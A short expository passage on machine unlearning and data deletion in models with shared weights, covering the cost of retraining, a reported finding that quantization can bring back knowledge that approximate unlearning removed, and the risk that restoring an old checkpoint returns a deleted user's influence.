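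A person's lessons are hardest to remove from shared weights. The same kind of retraining is the most reliable method, but it can be very expensive, and other users' later reactions may still carry an indirect trace of the lessons. Cheaper methods, known as approximate unlearning, adjust the finished model so that it no longer produces the unwanted material, but they may only hide it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with unlearning methods designed to keep them useful still retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. A small change to a weight often stays inside its rounding cell, so rounding can undo the unlearning. In-cell learning relies on the same effect to recover a released file.

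Deletion can also conflict with restoring old versions. Suppose a service removes someone's data in June, and in July an engineer withdraws a faulty update by restoring the checkpoint from May. That checkpoint learned from the deleted data, so the person's influence returns. The service needs to know which checkpoints learned from which users, which is another reason to record the lessons behind every candidate. After a deletion, it should retire the affected checkpoints and build a fallback version that excludes the deleted data. The safest fixed baseline is a model that has never learned from users, since no deletion request can require the service to retire it.
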